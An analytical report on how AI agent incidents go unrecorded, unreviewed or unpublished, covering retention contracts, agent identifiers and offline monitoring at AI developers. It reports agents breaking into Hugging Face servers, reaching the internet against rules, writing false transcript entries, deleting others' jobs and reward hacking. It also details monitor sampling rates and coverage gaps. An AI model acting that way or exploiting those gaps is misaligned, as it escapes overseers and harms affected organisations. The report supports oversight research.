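# How Much AI Agent Activity Goes Unlogged, Unreported or Undisclosed

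## What does it mean for agent activity to go unseen?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or an email account. Regulators and the public learn of only part of what agents do. In July 2026 an agent system broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, did not identify the model that powered the attack. Five days later OpenAI (2026), the developer of ChatGPT, said publicly that the agents were its own and that it had been testing their hacking ability when they reached the internet. For most of those five days, Hugging Face knew what had happened on its servers but not whose agents had done it.

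### Logs, transcripts and who holds them

A chatbot returns text to a person, who decides what to do with it, whereas an agent sends its output to a tool, which carries it out and returns the result to the model as new input. This loop can run thousands of times before a person looks. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree: a system is more of an agent the more it acts directly in the world, towards long-term goals, with little human intervention.

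An activity log is a stored record of an agent's actions, with times, tools used, inputs and results. A transcript is the full record of one agent run, including the model's messages and any saved reasoning the model wrote before acting. The difference matters when something goes wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions extract confidential data. Public advisories describe what the flaw allowed. To find out why the assistant complied, an investigator would need the email as the model received it, the intermediate prompts and the written reasoning. Even that reasoning is imperfect evidence, because it does not always match how the model arrived at its action.

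Four kinds of organisation may hold some piece of the record:

- the developer, which builds the model or the agent product;
- the deployer, which puts the agent to work and may or may not be the developer;
- the cloud host, which supplies the computers;
- the website or service on which the agent acts.

Chan and colleagues write that the deployer can in principle see all of an agent's inputs and outputs, but may choose not to store them out of respect for users' privacy. A service's operator sees only the requests that reach it. A cloud host can notice a very large deployment by the computing power it uses. Someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own hardware has no outside deployer.

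In the Hugging Face case, the records were split between two companies. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions, enough to reconstruct the timeline and list the credentials touched. OpenAI had the prompts and the written reasoning. Records can also be split deliberately, as in a scheme that OpenAI is testing with early customers. The customer receives the full safety alert about its own traffic, while OpenAI sees only the alert's category and severity unless the customer chooses to share more.

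### What counts as an incident

In this report, an incident is an event in which an agent's action caused harm or went beyond what its operator had authorised. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Published definitions differ, which affects how many incidents are counted. Ezell and colleagues require direct or indirect harm, and quote the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which uses "hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to an incident. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) does not require harm. It defines an incident as a documented departure from a rule held by a specified party, whether the user, the developer or a third party.

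In one of their cases, a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project. It caused no harm only because a human maintainer refused to merge the code. The case is a near miss if an incident requires harm, but it is an incident if unauthorised action is enough.

What counts as one incident is just as unsettled. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, and Lemieux and Abouzeid would count a coordinated group of agents breaking a rule as one incident. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed agent failures, also gives a coordinated campaign one record, however many victims it had. Any estimate of the percentage of incidents that go unseen depends on choices like these.

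### Five steps from act to public knowledge

Between an agent's act and public knowledge of it lie five steps:

1. Someone's system records the act.
2. A person, or a monitor (software that reads transcripts and flags suspicious ones), examines the record.
3. Someone recognises the act as an incident.
4. The organisation responsible reports it to a regulator.
5. Someone publishes it.

People can examine a record of agent activity without recognizing its significance. According to OpenAI's technical report on the break-in, a security tool raised an alert on 27 June about agents scanning the company's research network. Responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation in which agents were using a software store as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. In late May, another team had already seen an agent using the message board and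 agents reaching the internet against the rules. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the significance of this was not apparent to the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July. More logging would not have fixed the problem, because people had looked at the records and for weeks nobody with the authority to act recognized what they meant.

A case can be published without passing the fourth step. According to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois arguably did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, but OpenAI published an account anyway. The five steps describe the usual route through the organisation that ran the agent, and a case can bypass that route.

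### The product formula

For incidents that take the ordinary route, the visible share is a product:

V = R × E × C × G × P

R is the share of all incidents that someone records. E is the share of recorded incidents that someone examines, C the share of examined incidents that someone recognises as an incident, G the share of recognised incidents that reach a regulator, and P the share of those that become public. The shares can be multiplied because each is conditional on the steps before it. A detection rate from one company's tests therefore cannot be multiplied by a publication rate from another company's database, since the two rates describe different incidents.

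Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of incidents leave a record, the company detects 30% of those, it escalates 50% of the detected ones to a regulator, and 20% of the escalated ones become public. Then V = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.024, or 2.4%. Detection here combines examination and recognition, so examining 60% of recorded incidents and recognising half of those would give the 30%.

| Step | Invented share | Incidents left out of 1,000 | Visible share if this step alone gains 10 points | Visible share if this step alone reaches 100% |
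|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 80% | 800 | 2.7% | 3.0% |
| Detected | 30% | 240 | 3.2% | 8.0% |
| Escalated to a regulator | 50% | 120 | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| Published | 20% | 24 | 3.6% | 12.0% |

Although no single share in the example is extremely low, 976 of 1,000 incidents never become public. Perfect recording would raise the visible share only from 2.4% to 3.0%. A ten-point improvement would help most at publication, the weakest step, because raising that share from 20% to 30% would increase the visible share by half.

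That answer holds for the public, but not for a regulator. The regulator in this example learns of 120 incidents, and publishing more would not increase that number. Perfect detection would raise it to 400, perfect escalation to 240 and perfect recording to 150. The company itself knows of 240. A claim that an incident went unseen therefore has to specify who didn't see it, since an engineer may know about an incident that neither the regulator nor the person it harmed knows about.

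Two things complicate using the formula in practice. First, a rule that affects one step can weaken another. Arnold and Llerena point out that if a duty to report arises only from a company's risk assessments, and the law sets no minimum for those assessments, the company has a reason to do fewer of them or to do them less rigorously. Second, outsiders can also reveal incidents. Hugging Face found the July break-in on its own servers, without help from the company whose agents had caused it. If victims and other outsiders independently brought 5% of all incidents to light (again an invented figure), the visible share would be 1 − (0.976 × 0.95), or about 7.3%, and most of what the public knew would come from outsiders.

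### Unseen activity and unseen incidents

The share of agent activity that nobody looks at can be very different from the share of incidents that nobody learns of. In another invented example, a million agent runs contain 100 incidents. A reviewer who reads a random 5% of the runs will come across about five of the incidents. If a good monitor instead sends the reviewer the most suspicious 5%, those runs might include 80 of the incidents. In both cases 95% of the activity goes unread, but the reviewer misses about 95% of the incidents with random selection and 20% with the monitor.

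A company could examine 98% of its agents' activity and still miss half the incidents, if that half happened in the remaining 2%. This is plausible because people who intend harm can choose where to run their agents. Chan and colleagues note that a malicious actor could assemble and run an agent outside any deployer's view to avoid detection. Readers can infer little about missed incidents from how much activity a company logs or reviews unless they also know how it chose what to review and where the incidents happen.

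### Four settings

Agents run in four settings. In customer use, an agent works for an outside person or organisation. In internal use, it works for the developer's own staff. In an evaluation, someone gives it tasks to measure what it can or will do. In training, it attempts tasks and the results change the model. Chan and colleagues count internal use as deployment, even though people outside the company may not know the agent exists. The OpenAI case involved two of these settings. The message board first appeared in training runs in May, and the break-in happened during evaluations in July.

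A rate found in one setting cannot be assumed to hold in another, because the tasks, the safeguards and the people around the agent differ. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%) in the UK AI Security Institute's test. But the testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq, had the model providers' anti-hacking filters switched off to measure maximum capability. The 8% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often office assistants would behave this way.

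OpenAI's evaluation was unusual in its tasks as well. Its 898 problems included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. After the break-in, OpenAI ran such tasks again with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products, and found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This result is OpenAI's own and partly preliminary. It compares two set-ups on the same hacking problems, so it does not give a rate for customer use, where people set other tasks, connect tools that the developer never tested, and sometimes intend harm. A lower rate in customer use could still produce more incidents in total if customers run enough agents.

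Visibility also depends on whether agents are used internally by their developer or by customers. After the break-in, OpenAI rechecked millions of past training and evaluation runs with better detection methods, but a company can't do that with customer data it never stored. Outsiders see the least of developers' internal work, where Arnold and Llerena expect models to be more capable than the public ones and sometimes to run with fewer safeguards.

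Between 21 July and 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each disclosed that AI agents had acted outside their authorised scope. A commentary on Mondaq notes that, according to the public accounts, none of these incidents happened in ordinary commercial use. The three disclosures don't show whether such use is safer or whether incidents there are harder to find and less likely to be published.

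### No overall figure

Nobody appears to have estimated what share of agent incidents goes unseen, either across all settings or for customer use alone. Public incident collections are a poor basis for such an estimate. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents and corporate disclosures, acknowledges that incident databases rely on media coverage, so they miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that real-world data on agent failures is scarce and that no collection exists for the subtler failures organisations discover internally. *The Agent Incident Registry* states that its counts can't be used to estimate how often incidents occur, because it samples public disclosures and has no count of the agent runs they came from.

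The total number of incidents is unknown, so twenty-four published incidents could be 2.4% of a thousand or 24% of a hundred. If the published count rises next year, that could mean that more incidents occurred or that more of them were disclosed. Arnold and Llerena infer from the narrow wording of the reporting laws that "most incidents will go unreported". The inference is reasonable, but they had no count of incidents to check it against.

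## Which agent activity leaves no usable record?

Nobody can count all agent incidents, partly because some leave no record. Others leave a record that its holder has since deleted, or that covers only part of what happened. Which of these applies depends largely on how someone runs the agent and under what contract. Most of the evidence concerns customer use, for which developers publish their storage terms. Those terms don't cover developers' own tests, training and internal work.

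### How one act splits into several records

Suppose a company runs a purchasing agent on its own server. The agent sends requests to a model and receives replies through an interface (API) provided by the model's developer. The agent orders 1,000 parts from a supplier's website when it should have ordered 100.

The developer's servers receive the company's instructions and any tool results the company's software sends back, and they produce the model's messages, including each request to use a tool. The developer can't directly observe what the tool did. The browser runs on the company's server, so the company can log the pages, the clicks, the account used and the final order. The supplier sees a login and an order from an internet address. An investigator trying to learn why the agent chose the wrong quantity would need all of these records and would have to match them by time, because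 nothing in an ordinary web request links it to a particular model conversation.

Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the storage documentation for its Claude models, states that the tools that let Claude operate a browser, a whole computer or a command line run on the customer's side. Screenshots and files from computer use stay in the customer's environment. Anthropic does not perform the browser actions or keep page content beyond its normal handling of API requests.

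The best record of what an agent did is therefore often one that only the deployer can make, and some products give the deployer little help in making it. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Ten provided detailed traces of the agent's actions with visible reasoning, and six showed summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user hit a usage limit. The researchers did not test the products, so some of these agents may keep logs that their makers don't mention.

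Even a detailed transcript can contain false entries. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found such entries, all small in scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated from OpenAI's July 2026 hacking evaluation.

### Thirty days, with exceptions

OpenAI publishes a single table of storage periods for its API, while Anthropic spreads its terms over several pages. *How long do you store my data?* covers consumer plans, *How long do you store my organization's data?* covers business customers, and *Covered Models* sets special rules for models that Anthropic thinks carry elevated risk if misused. AWS's *Data retention* gives the terms for Amazon Bedrock, through which Amazon's cloud business resells access to models from Anthropic and others.

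The table below shows who, besides the customer, holds the model's messages. The customer decides what to keep, subject to any legal duty to keep logs.

| Way of running the agent | Outside holder of the messages | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Claude apps, including Claude Code, on a consumer plan | Anthropic | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Agent service that the developer hosts | OpenAI or Anthropic | Until the customer deletes them |
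| OpenAI's API, standard terms | OpenAI | Usually up to 30 days |
| Anthropic's API, standard terms | Anthropic | Up to 30 days |
| Claude Fable models through Anthropic's API | Anthropic | At least 30 days |
| Either API under a zero-retention contract | Nobody, with exceptions | None |
| Claude Fable models through Amazon Bedrock | AWS | Up to 30 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 through Amazon Bedrock | Nobody | None |
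| Open-weight model on the user's own hardware | Nobody | None |

The standard terms are less clear than the table suggests. On its page for business customers, Anthropic commits to deleting API inputs and outputs within 30 days. In its developer documentation, it says that it keeps no conversation content by default, except for the Covered Models. A customer couldn't tell from those two pages whether Anthropic still had a transcript from three weeks ago.

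How long a record of an agent's activity is kept can depend more on the contract than on the software. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs on the user's machine. If an organisation collects its staff's sessions through Anthropic's Compliance API, Anthropic stores the transcripts for six years unless the organisation sets another period. If a programmer instead runs it with an ordinary API key, the 30-day terms apply. Under a zero-retention contract, Anthropic keeps no prompts or replies, although it may keep usage statistics.

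A 30-day retention limit is short if people discover incidents late. A team at OpenAI saw an agent using the improvised message board in late May 2026, and Hugging Face published its disclosure about seven weeks later, on 16 July. A 30-day limit would have erased the May transcripts by the end of June. OpenAI could go back to them because they came from its own training runs, which the customer terms don't cover.

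How many incidents a company loses the records of depends on how long they take to discover. As a hypothetical example, suppose half of all incidents are discovered within 60 days and the chance of discovery stays constant over time. The share discovered within 30 days is then 1 − 0.5^(30/60), or about 29%. A company that deletes all records after 30 days would have none for the other 71% by the time they were discovered.

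Both developers keep some material longer. Anthropic stores inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated classifiers flag them as violating its usage policy, and stores the classifiers' scores for up to seven years. OpenAI keeps logs beyond 30 days where the law requires it or where it needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. These exceptions help when software recognised a problem at the time. A transcript that the classifiers wrongly passed as harmless is deleted on schedule, so nobody can use it later to work out how much the classifiers missed.

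### Contracts under which the provider stores nothing

Under a contract term called zero data retention, the provider does not store a customer's prompts or the model's replies after answering the request. OpenAI grants this term to customers it approves, and Anthropic enables it separately for each customer organisation.

Automated checks still run under zero-retention contracts. Anthropic's real-time classifiers examine the traffic, and the company may keep flagged sessions for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images that its software identifies as possible child sexual abuse material. It can also withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, after written notice. Under one of the replacement arrangements, its staff may read the content that classifiers flag.

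A provider that stores nothing has trouble detecting harm that becomes apparent only over many requests, because it has no earlier requests to compare with the current one. OpenAI acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing checks for zero-retention customers look at each interaction individually. It says these checks can miss, for example, people who coordinate across several accounts or an agent that carries on after someone has told it to stop.

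Under the contracts, zero retention also depends on who hosts the agent. It is unavailable for the agent services that OpenAI and Anthropic host, because those services have to save the session to continue it. It is available when the customer runs the agent on its own machines and calls Anthropic's API only for the model's replies. The browser, computer-use and command-line tools are all eligible, so customers can give an agent very broad powers to act while leaving the developer without a stored transcript. Anthropic's API does not block zero-retention customers or return an error when they use a feature that stores data, such as its code-execution tool, which keeps data for up to 30 days.

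OpenAI makes customers with these controls responsible for their users' compliance with its policies and for any reporting the law requires. If such a customer's agent causes harm and the customer keeps no log, the affected party may have the only evidence.

Anthropic tried to close this gap for its most capable models. From 9 June 2026, its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required prompts and outputs to be stored for 30 days on every platform that offered those models. Anthropic's reason, which OpenAI later gave too, was that some misuse can be detected only across many requests. According to OpenAI, customers with strict confidentiality obligations objected to such requirements, and Anthropic soon accommodated them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a replacement, to be phased in from autumn 2026, that stores the monitoring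 data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) covered the plan on 1 September. Until the replacement is ready, eligible customers may use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal business applications.

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which gives OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert, works on a similar principle. In its zero-retention version, automated systems look for patterns across a customer's stored requests, which stay on infrastructure the customer controls. This is better than storing nothing, because a record exists and software reads it. But an outside investigator would need the customer's cooperation to see the content, and the customer's own agent may have caused the harm.

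Neither company's published terms include the share of API traffic that runs under zero retention. Demand for zero retention comes partly from sectors where an agent's mistakes could be serious. Anthropic developed its replacement for zero retention with more than 100 customers in fields including finance, healthcare, telecommunications and government.

### Buying the model from a cloud company

A customer who uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock deals with AWS, and Anthropic does not receive the transcripts. Each customer has a retention setting in Bedrock, and Bedrock refuses a request if that setting is below the minimum the model requires.

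Whether AWS keeps transcripts depends on the model. To use the Claude Fable models, customers must accept a setting that lets AWS keep prompts and replies for up to 30 days and lets its staff review them. AWS says the models' provider requires this human review as a condition of access, so the developer has delegated transcript review to its reseller. Claude Opus 4.8 has no such requirement, and AWS stores nothing from it, whatever setting the customer chooses. If an agent built on Opus 4.8 and run through Bedrock were involved in an incident, neither AWS nor the model's developer would have a stored transcript.

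By contrast, Anthropic handles the data itself for Claude in Microsoft Foundry and for a separate product, Claude Platform on AWS. Two customers who both say they use Claude on Amazon's cloud may therefore have their transcripts with different companies, or with none.

This makes it harder to find patterns across requests. If someone split a harmful project between Anthropic's own API and Bedrock, Anthropic would have records of one part and AWS would have, at most, records of the rest. Neither company would have the full sequence unless they shared those records.

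### Models on the user's own hardware

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's numerical parameters, so anyone can download and run it. The developer then receives none of the model's messages, and there is no API provider to store them. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues for collecting incident reports along the whole deployment supply chain because the model's developer cannot observe what happens. It cites University of Toronto researchers who demonstrated in June 2026 that a publicly available model running locally could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The demonstration does not show how often anyone does this in practice.

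When someone installs an agent on a laptop and connects it to a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, the agent software runs locally but the model's messages still travel to a provider's servers. Seven of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied have open-source software around the model, but nearly all 30 depend on models from these three families. The sample leans towards commercial products because the researchers left out development frameworks and tools that companies build for their own staff.

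The broadest count of publicly available agent software comes from the UK AI Security Institute. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 agent tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. A tool might search the web, edit a file or send a cryptocurrency payment. All the tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most common open standard for connecting agents to outside software, and they come in 19,388 packages called MCP servers.

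The 3,854 of those packages with available download figures were downloaded 78 million times. Over the 16 months, the share of downloads going to tools that change something, rather than read or analyse data, rose from 27% to 65%. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a computer. Software development accounted for about 90% of downloads.

These numbers measure installation. One download might serve thousands of agent runs or none, and a programmer who sets up a new virtual machine may download the same package again. The count leaves out cached copies, private mirrors, tools that run on remote servers and the ready-made connectors in chat products. Stein warns that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out. The count may also miss more tools over time, because agents that can write a tool when they need one may never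 publish it. In February 2026, 62% of new packages showed signs of AI assistance, up from 6% in January 2025.

Developers may also be able to see some of the activity behind the 78 million downloads. In Stein's example of a typical download, someone adds a browser tool to a programming agent such as Claude Code, whose model runs on Anthropic's servers. The study is better evidence that a growing share of the tools people install for agents can alter things, and that many of these tools run on the user's own computer, where the user decides whether to keep a log of what the tool did. This method does not measure the share of agents that run on open-weight models, with no provider at all.

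### Agents the employer doesn't know about

When an employee uses a personal account to run an agent on work files, the session doesn't appear in the employer's account logs. The developer keeps it under its consumer terms, which for Claude means until the employee deletes it and for up to 30 days after that. If a customer database goes missing, the company may not know that an agent was involved or which developer to ask. If the employee had used an open-weight model on a personal laptop, there would be no developer to ask, though the company's network might have logged the connection to the database.

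Company surveys cannot reveal this activity, because managers can report only the use they know about. In a survey of 1,993 companies by the consultancy McKinsey in June and July 2025, 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. Staufer and colleagues, who cite the survey, caution that such reports are prone to conflicts of interest and hype.

Surveying employees directly would give a closer estimate but has other problems. Security vendors sponsor many surveys of unapproved AI use, and they benefit from alarming results because they sell products for detecting it. Stein notes that user surveys often fail to separate agents from ordinary chatbots, so an employee who pasted a paragraph into a chatbot may count the same as one who gave an agent access to the company's email. A percentage of employees also doesn't measure how many times agents ran or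 how many incidents occurred.

### What a website can tell about its visitor

In 2024 Chan and colleagues proposed agent identifiers, signals that show whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction and, if so, which one. Unlike a watermark, which marks a piece of text or an image, an identifier would cover everything an agent does, including the requests it sends to other people's services. In the example of the wrong order, the supplier would know from the identifier that software had placed the order and whose software it was.

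Existing web technology offers several ways for an agent to identify itself to a website, some harder to fake than others. Every browser sends a user-agent string, a short text that names the software making the request, but any program can send any string, including Chrome's. A developer can also publish the internet addresses its agents use, so a website can check whether a request came from one of them. The strongest method is a digital signature. The agent's software signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a public key the developer has published.

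At the end of 2025, seven of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined had published stable user-agent strings and IP address ranges, and only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Six used Chrome-like strings with residential or local IP addresses, which made their requests resemble those of a person at home.

The same study also found that 21 of the 30 agents have no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. This figure covers disclosure to an agent's own users and to third parties, not just to websites. It counts missing documentation, which doesn't prove that these agents conceal that they are AI. Makers of business agents generally leave disclosure to the company that deploys them, so the same product may identify itself as AI at one company but not at another.

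Developers have a commercial reason not to label their agents, because websites can block agents they recognise. Browser Use, which makes one of the 30 agents, advertises that its agent gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human". Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser agent, argues that an assistant fetching a page for a user works just as a human assistant would, and so need not follow the instructions that websites post for automated visitors. The comparison has some merit, since few people would expect a human assistant to identify themselves as one before opening a web page. But a human assistant cannot make thousands of visits an hour, and a site owner who can't tell agents from people can't investigate what an agent did. Amazon threatened legal action over Comet's failure to identify itself.

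The same ambiguity makes undeclared agent traffic hard to measure. A website can count visitors that carry a recognisable label, but if an agent sends Chrome's user-agent string from a home IP address, the site will count it as human unless its behaviour gives it away. The agents that imitate people best are the most likely to be missed. Product counts like those of Staufer and colleagues don't show how much traffic there is either, because a single popular agent could send more requests than the other 29 combined.

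Identifiers would work best for agents that run as their makers intended. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had reached the internet against the rules, and a signing system built for a commercial product would probably not have covered them. Agents can also start other agents, and Chan and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that there was no way to tell when this had happened. An intact signature identifies the product but not the customer or the run. The website has to ask the developer for those details within about a month, before the transcript is deleted under the standard API terms.

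## How much of the record does anyone examine?

Agents at the largest developers produce far more text than staff could read, so AI models do most of the reading. Nearly all published figures on this reading cover developers' internal use of agents. For customer use, developers mostly publish aggregate studies of what agents do, not searches for incidents.

### From transcript to reviewer

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes how OpenAI and Anthropic check their internal agents. A monitor flags suspicious transcripts, then people judge whether they are concerning and decide how to respond. Developers call this offline monitoring because it happens after the agent has acted, so it can reveal an incident but can't prevent the action that started it.

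People read few of the transcripts that monitors flag. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the two companies' published figures. At Anthropic, monitors flag roughly 100,000 internal transcripts a week. Automated filters discard most of these, a model summarises the rest, and people read about 50.

An incident can drop out at each stage. Coverage is the share of agent activity that the monitor examines at all. Recall is the share of true incidents within that activity that it flags. Survival is the share of those correctly flagged incidents that pass the filters and reach a person. Multiplying the three gives the share of recorded incidents that a person gets to see:

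share reaching a person = coverage × recall × survival

Multiplying invented values of 90%, 80% and 70% gives 50.4%. Coverage here has to refer to the activity where incidents happen, not to activity overall. A reviewer may also misjudge what they read, which lowers the share further.

Survival can't be calculated from the flag counts alone. The filters kept 50 of 100,000 flags, or 0.05%, but most of the discarded flags may have been false alarms. If all of them were, survival would be 100%. If the filters discarded flags at random, survival would be 0.05%, and even with perfect coverage and recall, only one incident in 2,000 would reach a person. The filters are presumably much better than random.

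People also wrongly dismiss flags. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that automated monitors flagged flaws in some training environments, the tasks on which the company trains its models. Human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, and the environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic examine internally

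Anthropic's monitors flag one or two transcripts in a thousand. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from this rate that the company's most-used internal platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and that people read about one in every one to two million of them. They infer that between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 of OpenAI's internal coding runs went to a person for review.

These ratios count only dedicated safety review. An engineer who gives an agent a task usually sees at least the result. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists informal monitoring during ordinary use and checks on proposed code changes as separate safeguards. Such checks would catch an agent that broke the engineer's program, but they are less likely to catch one that delivered working code after doing something unauthorised.

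A transcript in these counts may also cover much less than a whole assignment. Anthropic has reported about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time. If they produced all 50 to 100 million weekly transcripts, each transcript would cover only three to six minutes of an agent's time. This is a rough check because the two figures may not describe the same set of agents. Still, a reviewer who opens one transcript probably often sees only part of a longer job.

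Coverage at Anthropic varies enormously with the kind of traffic. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the sampling rates that Anthropic published that month:

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Reply only | 100% |
| Replies with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Reply only | 5% |
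| Consequential tool calls from common coding agents | Prompt and reply | 25% |
| Other API traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and reply | 0.2% |
| All other traffic | Prompt and reply | 0.02%, inconsistently |

At a 0.2% sampling rate, the monitor would have a 1 in 500 chance of seeing a single harmful request. Longer incidents are easier to catch. If an incident involved 100 requests and the system sampled each one independently, the monitor would have an 18% chance of seeing at least one, though that one might look harmless by itself. According to the commentary, the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment risk rating all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

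In March 2026, a researcher from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's internal monitoring covered only Claude Code and left out calls made by subagents, which are agents that another agent starts. On 31 August, Anthropic said it had extended offline monitoring to most other forms of internal use of its frontier agents. It did not give sampling rates for this wider coverage, and the August table shows that traffic can count as monitored when the monitor reads one request in 500.

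Some activity was never available to the monitor. In one case the commentary describes, an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Subagents that were also unmonitored took part, and one deleted a large number of other jobs. Staff learned of the deletion because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

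*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that its monitoring misses less than 0.1% of traffic. The paper also notes that OpenAI's monitors of written reasoning did not run on the hacking evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Both can be true, because a company can monitor nearly all of one category of activity and none of another. The outside investigators estimated that even the full set of transcripts from those evaluations was missing about 10% of the agents' activity, because software containers had reset or runs had ended early.

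Anthropic had a similar gap in its review of evaluations. It monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. It found three cases of its models gaining unauthorised access to real computer systems only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to investigate in July. The office of US Representative Casar has twice asked Anthropic whether anyone noticed unusual activity before 23 July and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs.

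Companies can re-examine stored transcripts with a better monitor. Anthropic did this with its recent internal evaluations, looking for models that had broken out of their test environments. In the tests that used its own isolation software, it found no model that had broken through to outside resources, although models had made use of some faulty settings. Anthropic did not publish what share of escapes this search would catch, so outsiders can't tell how many it could have missed.

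Anthropic also re-examined chats between its models and outside contractors who rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting had switched off the biological-weapons classifiers and the logging of their flags for these chats from May 2025 to April 2026. A model later reviewed transcripts that Anthropic had retained and flagged 62, excluding deliberate safety tests. Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. These were ordinary chats rather than agent runs, but the case shows that review can fail for eleven months while the records survive.

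### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. The companies gave METR non-public information about how they used and monitored AI, and could redact it from the published report. METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

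The executive summary gives no figure for the share of agent activity that went unreviewed at any of the four companies. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that real monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers can't tell from these summaries whose monitoring was weaker.

Even this qualitative finding adds to what is public about Google and Meta, because GovAI knew of no company other than Anthropic and OpenAI that had published information about its offline monitoring.

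### Why outsiders can't judge the monitoring

GovAI concludes that outsiders can't assess how well OpenAI's and Anthropic's offline monitoring works overall from what the companies publish. Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harmful action a misaligned model might take, but they don't report the results needed for that assessment.

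Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag the synthetic attacks, but not how often those transcripts pass the later filters and reach a person. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that it did not extensively evaluate the summarising and human review steps. The changelog of Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) corrects wording that could have led readers to think the company had tested a whole monitoring system, when it had tested one key component.

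OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI objects that this means little if employees notice only obvious cases. Suppose there were 120 incidents, employees noticed the 20 most obvious, and the monitor flagged those 20 and nothing else. OpenAI could truthfully report that the monitor found everything employees had found, even though it found only 17% of all incidents.

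Tests on known problems may also overstate how well monitors work during training. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic tested its training monitors on known cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward without doing the task properly. The monitors reliably detected about 90% of them. The test could include only cases Anthropic already knew about, which may be easier to detect than those nobody has found.

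GovAI asks companies to report four quantities:

- the fraction of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment;
- the fraction of synthetic attack transcripts that the whole pipeline sends to human review;
- the fraction of those that the human reviewers escalate;
- the time between an attack and its detection.

It also asks them to make synthetic attacks resemble hypothetical real ones, because otherwise the second and third figures would apply to little beyond the test. An outsider with all of this information could fill in the formula above, but the answer would still depend on how well the company had imagined the attacks, which is hard to check from outside.

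Some information about delays is already public. Anthropic says that reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript, and within a few days early in a model's deployment. In an incident OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. This single case, which OpenAI chose to publish, doesn't establish a typical delay.

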